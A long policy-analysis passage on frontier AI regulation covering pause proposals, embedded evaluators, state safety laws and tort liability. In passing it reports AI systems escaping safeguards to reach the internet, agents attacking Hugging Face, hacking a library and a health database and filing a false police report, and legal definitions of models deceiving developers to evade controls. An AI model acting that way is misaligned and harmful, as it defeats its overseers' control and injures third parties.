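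The Enron comparison supports a stricter conclusion than the one Karpf draws. US law already required Enron to have its accounts audited, but Enron chose and paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which failed despite the legal mandate. A law that only required every frontier developer to admit evaluators could have the same weakness. Bank examiners differ from Arthur Andersen mainly in that they work for the state, and a law based on Amodei's principles would need to settle who picks and pays the evaluators.

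The writer SE Gyges (2026) says in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. Part of the evidence is METR's own acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that sceptics also point to financial ties between METR and Anthropic, and that these would make METR unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

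Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms of METR's access, and those terms answer some of the criticism. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, and three weeks after the announcement it published a finding that was awkward for the company. That is decent evidence of independence, though it comes from only one report. The complaint about staffing still looks fair, since METR has six people inside a company that has recruited thousands. The complaint about authority will also hold as long as the arrangement is voluntary.

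In his November essay, Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", because a single company that doesn't go along with the others could put the public at risk. That is hard to reconcile with Karpf's accusation that Amodei believes the AI industry can regulate itself.

Karpf's other charge is that Anthropic asks the government to mandate what Anthropic already does. This fits embedded evaluators well, but not the 60 to 90 day wait, which is at least four times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted.

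### Why a worried company doesn't just slow down

Sacks objects to pacing from the opposite direction. Olson writes that Sacks has repeatedly dismissed the push for regulation as an attempt at regulatory capture. Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have also pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could lock in their lead.

That concern best fits the September plan, in which the leaders would agree on limits among themselves. The November principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a smaller competitor could continue at full speed until it caught up. But Amodei also wants the government to "crack down on distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. He presents this as a way to keep China behind, but it would also protect Anthropic from low-cost imitators.

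Sacks's September post against a regulatory approval process suggests a simpler objection, that executives who think they are going too fast can already slow down. Some people agree even though they fear AI far more than he does. Häggström thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do.

Competition law explains only part of the companies' reluctance. It may be why Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging", but a company that slows down on its own doesn't face that legal problem.

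A company that paused for half a year might fall behind several competitors, and they might be less careful. According to Amodei, only a few months usually separate the leading US developers, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. The competition is real. Constantin notes that the day before Amodei's November essay, Google DeepMind attributed a leap in its Gemini models to self-improvement.

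Amodei also thinks a leading company can improve how other companies behave, a strategy he calls the Race to the Top. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join. After a few recruits do this, he says, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

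Mowshowitz accepts that the recruiting effect exists but thinks the tradeoff is bad. He argues that Anthropic's example also encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence, and he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. He also says that, by Amodei's account, the strategy would still work if Anthropic were in second place. If he is right, Anthropic could slow down more than it has without losing its influence. Much depends on how quickly a company loses influence as it falls behind, and Amodei's evidence on this is mostly his experience with recruits.

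Companies have slowed down on their own, at least briefly. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic have spoken of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Investors did not seem alarmed by Anthropic's six-week delay. The company's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), though one day of trading is a poor guide to what a much longer delay would cost.

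### Whether Anthropic slowed down

METR's November report offers the best evidence so far on whether Amodei's company, Anthropic, followed his advice. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR's researchers estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. They believed that much of the speedup came from AI helping with the research.

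The estimate is uncertain. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure about it too. The estimate also covers only tasks with clear instructions, not AI progress as a whole.

ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's AI development had accelerated compared with the previous year. The headline could give the impression that this happened after Amodei called for a slowdown in his September essay, but METR didn't compare Anthropic's pace with August. Most of the acceleration could have come before the essay, in which Amodei said that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. The finding is still embarrassing for a company that wants everyone to slow down, but METR would need to repeat the measurement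 every few months to show whether Anthropic was moving faster or slower in October than just before the essay.

Anthropic's statements largely agree with METR's. According to Constantin, the company has said that it meets its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. The redactions kept outsiders from learning how it meets that threshold.

Anthropic took more practical steps on 30 November. Besides delaying pretraining, it has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The transfers may be the most important of these measures, because they take people away from capability research for longer than 14 days or six weeks. An embedded evaluator could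 also confirm them fairly easily.

Anthropic announced all this under pressure from people who had once been its allies. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day of its stock market debut to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company, and some argued that it had pushed the industry closer to self-improving AI.

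### The leaked bill

Some of that distrust dates from October 16, when Politico published a confidential draft of an AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) gives the threshold as more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would in effect have been the only agency able to stop a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*.

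*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the bill. They said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop and was weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would not have required outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would have overridden some state laws. Other critics accused the company of letting tech firms set an acceptable number of deaths, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026).

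The attack on Hugging Face shows how much the threshold matters. Amodei wrote that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under the leaked draft, a government that wanted to stop OpenAI's research model in July would have had to persuade a court that a disaster on the scale of the threshold was about to happen, and the attack itself fell far short of that scale. Under the November principles, the government would have needed to find only an "unacceptable risk to the public", and the agents' behaviour might well have met that standard.

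An Anthropic spokesperson at first defended the draft, saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". The company then said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei later said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, but that his team had gone beyond its task and he had not read the document himself, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

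This is better evidence for the capture claim than anything in the two essays. A developer wrote the conditions under which the government could stop it, partly because lawmakers had asked it to, and set them so high that its usual allies objected. Amodei's explanation may clear him of bad faith, but companies can gain control of their regulation without it, because they have staff to draft bills and congressional offices want the help. But Anthropic lost a good deal of trust over the leak, and by the end of November Amodei was asking for licensed testers, a lower bar for blocking models and more freedom for the states. Congress has not passed either version.

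## Rules that attach to the company

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have. Their laws give the largest developers ongoing duties that apply regardless of which models they are training or selling. None of the laws limits how fast a company may develop AI.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. Dean Ball joined the White House's science and technology office after co-writing the paper, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is a legal scholar.

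### Why the company and not the model

Compute thresholds become outdated as developers learn to get more from less computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that the count is hard to define. A regulator would have to decide whether to include computation lost when a training run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, and computation that another model used to write the training data. If a developer used a model above the threshold to discover a better design, then used that design to train a new model below it, the regulator would also have to decide whether the new model inherits the old one's legal status. Two states could reasonably give different answers, and the law would then cover a model in one state but not in the other.

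To avoid counting altogether, lawmakers could try a law that applies once a model shows a dangerous property, such as a tendency to deceive its developer. But researchers disagree about how to measure these properties. Such a law would also give developers a reason not to test for them, since a company could avoid being covered by never testing its models.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each far below the threshold. In another of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a powerful agent without secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker model that contains it. The two could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone.

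Rules on how AI is used have a different gap. If a model learns during training to deceive people, a bank that buys it probably can't detect or fix the problem, and the model may defraud the bank itself. Legislators would also have to predict what people will do with a general-purpose model. Ball and Ramakrishnan think use-based rules burden far more organisations than rules on AI companies do. They point to a Texas bill under which an employer might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

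A company changes more slowly than its models, and the same managers are responsible for all of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. Once a drug has left the factory, the manufacturer can do little to make it more dangerous, so regulators approve drugs one at a time. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by mismanaging something else, so regulators supervise the whole bank. A frontier developer is more like the bank, because it might use a flawed model to help build its next model or guard its computers. Ball had already argued in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that these firms need "macroprudential" supervision, a banking term for rules that protect the whole system as well as each firm's customers.

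The attack on Hugging Face a year later fits this argument well, because it began inside a single company.

### What would trigger the rules, and what they would require

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample spending trigger would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to do so in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and they say a law could count spending on computation alone. They also discuss a hybrid, in which training one model above a compute threshold brings the company's other risky activities under the law.

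They argue about whom the law should cover but take no position on what covered companies should have to do, so someone could accept their whole argument and still want a very weak law. At a minimum, a company might have to disclose how it trains, tests and guards its systems. A stricter law could require a written plan for managing risks, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble nuclear regulation, with licences and constant inspections.

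The approach does make some duties easier to write. A company could report every few months on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it had found in its systems, and nobody would need to decide whether the latest update counted as a new model.

### The laws in three states

All three states chose a version of the hybrid. Under their laws, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

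The duties mostly concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping human control.

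The table follows the enacted texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations; for the full duties, also revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
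| Duties of every frontier developer | Publish basic facts about each new model; report critical safety incidents; make no misleading claims about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers | Same, without the whistleblower protection | Same as California |
| Extra duties of large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments; send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every 3 months; give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | Framework and summaries as in California; register every 2 years; share the cost of oversight | Same as California; register every year; share the cost of oversight; undergo an independent audit every year |
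| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
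| Enforcer | Attorney General; incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

New York and Illinois can also charge a large developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to register.

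Legislators in California and New York started with stricter bills. The maximum penalty in California's SB 53 was originally $10 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. New York's penalties were $10 million and $30 million until an amendment cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The first version that New York's governor signed also banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The final version, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) dates to 27 March 2026, has no such ban. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that both states also considered requiring outside evaluations but dropped the idea.

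Illinois became the first state to require an annual audit when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard because they are similar and the leading developers operate in all three states.

A federal law could still override state AI laws. CSIS describes a federal task force that Trump created in December 2025 to challenge them in court. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency, so such a contract could exempt a company from some of the law's duties without a vote in Congress.

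### Three organisations in January 2028

Suppose that all three laws are fully in force and that three invented organisations operate in all three states.

**Alder** has trained a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and earns $40 billion a year, so every duty in the table applies to it. California requires it to publish and follow a framework, summarise its risk assessments for each new model it releases, report on risks from internal use, and protect staff who raise concerns. New York requires all of this except the whistleblower measures, and also requires Alder to register and help pay for the office that oversees it. Illinois requires all of these measures and an audit. In practice, Alder would probably use one framework for all three states and report every incident within 72 hours.

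**Birch** has trained a similar model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and publishes its weights, so anyone can download and modify it. It earns $200 million. Publishing the weights counts as deploying the model under all three laws, so Birch must post a page of basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. It must also report incidents by the same deadlines as Alder and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also forbid it to punish safety staff for warning the authorities. But none of the laws requires Birch to assess whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

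Birch can also break most of these rules without being fined under any of the three laws, because their penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. An employee whom Birch punished for speaking up could sue the company in California. A state might try to enforce the other duties through general consumer protection law, but that would be less certain to work.

**Cedar**, a hospital chain with $6 billion in revenue, uses Alder's model to summarise patients' records and suggest drug doses. Cedar earns far more than Birch, but it has never trained a frontier model, so it has no duties under any of the three laws. Fine-tuning Alder's model on Cedar's records wouldn't change this in California or New York, which count only the computation an organisation used itself. If the model suggested a fatal dose, Alder probably wouldn't have to report the death, because an ordinary error is not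 a loss of control. Cedar's duties would have to come from medical law or rules on deployers.

Birch's position depends heavily on the choice of trigger. If it used H100 chips at the speed assumed earlier, its training run would have taken:

2 × 10²⁶ operations ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second) ≈ 111 million chip-hours

At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $220 million, which is more than Birch earns in a year, so investors must be paying for some of it. Revenue measures what a company sells, so a rule based on revenue can miss a developer that is building something powerful with investors' money.

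*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes a federal law that would cover Birch. The law would apply to a company that has a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample sets a $1 billion threshold, which Birch would meet only if it spent another $780 million on other research.

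The revenue trigger also works with a delay. If Birch's revenue jumped to $5 billion in 2028, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2029.

### Whether the company has to answer for anything important

These laws give critics of the pause debate some of what they ask for. Each company must answer to an attorney general for specified conduct and pay a penalty if it falls short of its obligations, which it can't meet just by pausing for six months.

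The main weakness is that the company writes most of the standards it has to meet. Its framework must describe how it decides that a model is too dangerous and what it will do in that case, but the laws don't set the threshold. Suppose Alder promises to hold back any model that can guide a beginner through every step of making a dangerous virus. If its next model can manage nine steps out of ten, Alder can release it without breaking the promise. Alder could also replace the promise with a weaker one, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

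ARI distinguishes between checking whether a company followed its framework (compliance) and checking whether the framework was good enough (adequacy). In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI complains that no existing law requires safety practices to be adequate, and that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its own commitments in the past two years. The complaint fits American law better than European law, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce the risks. Under the state laws, a company that ignores its published framework can at least now face a fine.

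The Illinois audit is mostly a compliance check. The auditor reports on whether the company has substantially followed the law and on the quality of its internal controls. The company and its auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. ARI wants government examiners to do this work at first. If private auditors later took over some of it, their fees would pass through a fund run by the regulator, and the government would eventually choose one of the two auditors for each type of risk. The government would always judge adequacy itself. ARI would also make each company name an officer responsible for its framework.

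California's law already applied in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI almost certainly counts as a large frontier developer under the law, and OpenAI's framework had to cover risks from internal use, including the risk of a model getting around oversight.

It is much less clear whether OpenAI had to report the attack under SB 53. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, which rules out most of the definitions of a critical safety incident. The remaining definition requires a model to have deceived its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, so it could have argued that the exclusion applied. Legislators had narrowed some of the definitions to incidents that cause harm, according to the California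 State Assembly analysis. Narrower definitions reduce paperwork but also make the law less useful for learning from near misses.

For a company like Alder, the fines are tiny. It earns $40 billion a year, or about $76,000 a minute:

$1,000,000 ÷ $76,000 per minute ≈ 13 minutes of revenue

A $3 million penalty equals about 40 minutes of Alder's revenue, and even the $30 million in New York's earlier version would have equalled less than seven hours. A cap of 1% of annual revenue would allow a fine of $400 million. An attorney general could seek penalties for several violations at once, and a lawsuit can embarrass a company or expose its internal documents. But the fine itself probably wouldn't stop Alder from releasing a model it expected to earn billions from.

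The states are only starting to build the offices that will enforce these laws. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, about six weeks before the deadline for developers to register (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Charging large developers for the cost of oversight should help fund these offices, but it may not help them hire experts who could earn far more at the companies they oversee.

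Even with good enforcement, the public would learn little about particular incidents. All three states exempt incident reports from public records laws and plan to publish only annual summaries without company names. People who are harmed can't sue under the New York or Illinois law, but they keep any other legal rights they have. New York's act preserves a large developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for a catastrophe. A defendant might try to argue that its own AI was such a factor. California's AB 316 rules out that kind of argument.

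The laws also cover much the same dangers that pause advocates worry about. Gebru and her co-authors wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for discrimination and exploitation. None of the three laws requires either, so a law can apply to the right company without covering the harms people complained about. Ball and Ramakrishnan likewise leave out narrow systems, such as software that processes insurance claims or recognises faces.

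### Restructuring, small developers and large incumbents

The objection that a company could avoid these rules by splitting itself up is the easiest to answer, because the state laws combine the revenue of all affiliates. If Alder divided itself into 100 subsidiaries, each earning $400 million and so below the threshold, its revenue under these laws would still be $40 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that banking, labour and bankruptcy law have similar ways to look past a company's formal structure. Regulators would also probably notice if a frontier developer suddenly broke itself up, because there are so few of them. A close partner that neither controls the developer nor shares an owner with it could still stay outside the count.

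Small developers with dangerous models are a harder problem. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists open-weight models and decentralised development among the main limits of regulating companies. If thousands of people modify Birch's model, no single company controls the resulting versions. California's legislators conceded in SB 53 that smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

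Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers will still pose distinctive risks, so rules for them will be necessary. If only a manageable number of smaller firms could build the dangerous systems, a second set of company rules might cover those firms. They admit they have no very good answer if the capabilities spread further. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They recommend investing heavily in defences, such as protecting critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI. That seems sensible, but other people would then have to prepare for the harm while the developer of the model had few duties.

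The state laws have a related gap even for large companies, because the required framework covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Alder built a swarm of small models, each below that threshold, it could leave them out of its framework. Ball and Ramakrishnan hoped company-based rules would handle cases such as this one, but the states lost part of that benefit by keeping the compute threshold.

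Critics also worry that regulation will protect the largest firms from competition. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* warns that licences and other entry requirements could do this. The direct effect of the state laws is the opposite, since Alder pays for audits and oversight while Birch does not.

The large companies may have gained more from keeping the requirements modest. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state's House unanimously, according to the Daily Herald. CSIS found that the state bills that became law mirror existing industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed. This is some evidence for the critics' claim that companies shape their own regulation. The Illinois bill is also evidence against that claim, because both companies backed it even though it included an audit requirement that California and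 New York had dropped.

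## Liability for companies and their leaders

Penalties under the three state laws go to the state, so people harmed by an AI system receive none of the money. They must rely on older law, mostly tort law, which lets people sue over wrongs such as carelessness or a dangerous product. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes tort liability as America's default way of governing frontier AI, because it almost certainly covers some of the harm developers cause even if Congress does nothing.

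### How a claim works

In a negligence claim, the court looks at how the company behaved. The claimant has to show that the company owed a duty to take reasonable care, that it fell short, and that its failure caused the damage. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. A company should take a precaution if:

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

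A company is careless if it leaves out a $10,000 safeguard that would remove a 1% chance of a $5 million injury, because the expected harm is $50,000.

In a product liability claim, the claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Lawyers call this liability "strict" because the company can lose even if it was careful. In practice, these claims overlap with negligence claims, because a court deciding whether a design was defective often compares it with a safer one the company could have used.

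Strict liability for products is fairly recent. In the early twentieth century, victims of mass-produced goods had to rely on warranties full of disclaimers or on negligence claims, which were very hard to prove. Legal scholars who had studied economics wanted manufacturers to bear the costs their goods imposed on others. The American Law Institute, a private body that summarises the law for judges, adopted their approach in 1964, and most states followed within a few years.

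| Step | Negligence | Product liability | The difficulty with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault or defect | The company owed a duty of care and broke it | The product had a defective design, a manufacturing fault or a missing warning | A chatbot may be a service, or speech, and not a product |
| Causation | The carelessness led to the harm | The defect led to the harm | A person made a decision between the chatbot's words and the harm |
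| Damage | Death, injury or damaged property | The same | Near misses don't count |
| Remedy | Compensation; punitive damages for malice or recklessness | The same | Most cases settle, often in secret |

### Garcia and Raine

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that his mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court in October 2024. The defendants were the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google.

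In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. Her ruling, as quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, treats Character.AI as a product where the claims concern defects in the app, but not where they concern "ideas or expressions within the app". On that reasoning, failing to check a child's age could make the app a defective product, but a character's views about death could not. This distinction will be hard to maintain, since much of a chatbot's design consists of training it to choose some words over others.

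The ruling decided less than the quotation suggests, because at that stage a judge assumes everything in the complaint is true and asks only whether the claimant could then win. Nobody had yet proved that there was a defect or that it caused Sewell's death. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for companies, goes further and says it was still undecided whether the chatbot was a product.

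The defendants in that case agreed to settle in January 2026, so the claim will now go unproven there. Fortune (2026) reported that the terms were secret and that the filings contained no admission of liability. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. According to Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, the agreement covered Google and both founders, and the defendants also settled four other cases.

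Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco that August. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. They also allege that it failed to disengage from dangerous conversations, and that OpenAI's efforts to keep users engaged worked against its safety measures.

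OpenAI answered that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. These arguments are largely about causation. The Raines will have to persuade a jury that a safer design would probably have changed what happened, which is hard to prove about any suicide.

In January 2026 a judge ordered 13 suits, including the Raines', to be coordinated, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). One court now handles trial preparation for all of them. By 1 December there were 33 suits. More than fifteen months after the Raines sued, the two sides are still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports OpenAI's position that it is a service, which would take it outside product liability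 law.

Even if OpenAI convinces courts that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, it could still lose the cases, because service providers can be liable for negligence. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a suit in which the insurer Nippon Life treats OpenAI as a kind of unlicensed lawyer after someone used ChatGPT to conduct their own litigation. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), some courts ask whether a particular feature, such as a warning or a default setting, works like the parts of ordinary products that courts already judge, which lets them avoid deciding whether the software as a whole is a product.

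It is harder to show that a company owed a legal duty to a victim who never used its chatbot. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

These cases can still hold companies accountable without a verdict because, as Chambers notes, a defendant may have to hand over records of its design choices, internal tests and risk assessments well before a trial. A settlement usually keeps those records from the public, though, and leaves later courts without a precedent. The Framework paper notes that the great majority of tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so the outcome of Garcia's case was typical.

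### Whether liability sets its own pace

Biilmann would rely on what he calls "natural pacing" instead of rules about speed. He argues that customers will pay much less for software that is randomly harmful, and that a company held accountable for its accidents must slow down until it can prevent them. The government would not need to decide what computer science anyone may do or how a model should behave. His main example is Waymo, which could not have expanded into new cities if its cars had regularly killed pedestrians and cyclists.

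In the post that Huamani quotes, Zuckerberg assumes that liability already works this way. Biilmann, however, expects natural pacing only if the law holds companies to account, and so far no court has made a chatbot developer pay for a death.

Robotaxis are an odd choice of example, because California doesn't rely on liability alone to control how fast they are deployed. Waymo and its failed competitor Cruise both needed state permits before their cars could carry paying passengers without a driver. The aftermath of Cruise's October 2023 crash gives some idea of how much liability and permits each mattered. Cruise reportedly paid the injured pedestrian between $8 million and $12 million. It also paid $1.5 million to the federal road-safety regulator and $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge over a false report. Together, these payments came to well under 1% of the more than $10 billion General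 Motors had put into the company.

The suspension of Cruise's permits did far more damage and took only three weeks. Cruise then voluntarily stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. Lost trust clearly mattered, as Biilmann would expect, but a regulator had acted first.

Biilmann is right that smaller AI accidents have come before any catastrophe. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed in November, lists several besides the Hugging Face attack. AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The complaint says companies were investigating dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of such events.

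Most of these events would produce little or no liability, because a tort claim requires damage. A library that repels a hacking attempt has almost nothing to sue for. The attempt may be an excellent warning that the developer can't control its agents, but tort law doesn't make the developer pay for a warning. This is a serious problem for natural pacing, which depends on companies learning from small accidents before they have a large one.

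OpenAI and Anthropic delayed some training in the autumn, in Anthropic's case by weeks, but neither said the prospect of a lawsuit was the reason.

### What a careful company would spend

Suppose a developer's next model carries a 1% chance of an accident causing $50 billion in harm. The company could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt, and if the accident happened, the victims would have a 50% chance of winning in court. A precaution costing $300 million would remove the risk.

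Expected harm = 1% × $50 billion = $500 million

Expected liability = 1% × 50% × $20 billion = $100 million

A precaution that costs $300 million and prevents $500 million of expected harm benefits society, and a company that skips it is negligent under Judge Hand's formula. But if the company's expected liability is only $100 million, skipping the precaution leaves it $200 million better off on average.

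Better courts would not fix this alone, and neither would a richer company:

| Expected liability | Victims win half the time | Victims always win |
|---|---|---|
| Company can pay $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million |
| Company can pay all $50 billion | $250 million | $500 million |

The company's expected loss exceeds the $300 million cost of the precaution only in the last cell. Both problems have to be solved before liability gives the company enough reason to take the precaution.

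The calculation leaves out some reasons for companies to be careful. Customers might leave after an accident even if every lawsuit failed, and a company's leaders may want to avoid causing deaths whether or not they would be held liable. But a lawsuit can take years, and executives who expect to have left by then may worry less about it.

For smaller harms, the gap between expected liability and expected harm shrinks or disappears. If an accident would cost $10 million and the victims could easily prove who caused it, the company could expect to pay for nearly all the harm, so it would have good reason to buy any precaution that cost less than the harm it was expected to prevent. Biilmann's argument is strongest for such accidents, but it fails for the very large ones that worry people who want a pause, including any that would leave no survivors to sue.

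### Charging for the catastrophe in advance

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from AI* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil argues that if nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe, courts should make developers pay for the risk earlier, in smaller cases that reveal it. For example, if an AI agent escaped its developer's controls and defrauded a few people, the developer would compensate them, and a jury could add punitive damages for the much greater harm that the same failure might have caused. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that requirement in such cases.

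In the example, expected liability falls $400 million short of expected harm. Suppose the same carelessness also leads, on average, to four smaller accidents of $10 million each, and the victims win two of the four cases. To make up the shortfall, punitive damages in each successful case would have to be:

$400 million ÷ 2 = $200 million

The company would now expect to lose more by skipping the precaution than by paying for it, and it would start losing money well before any catastrophe.

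That award is 20 times the compensation, which is a problem under the US Constitution. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be lawful. In 2007 it added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people who are not part of the case. The damages Weil proposes would be for harm that hasn't happened to anyone. A statute authorising them might help, but it could not override the Constitution.

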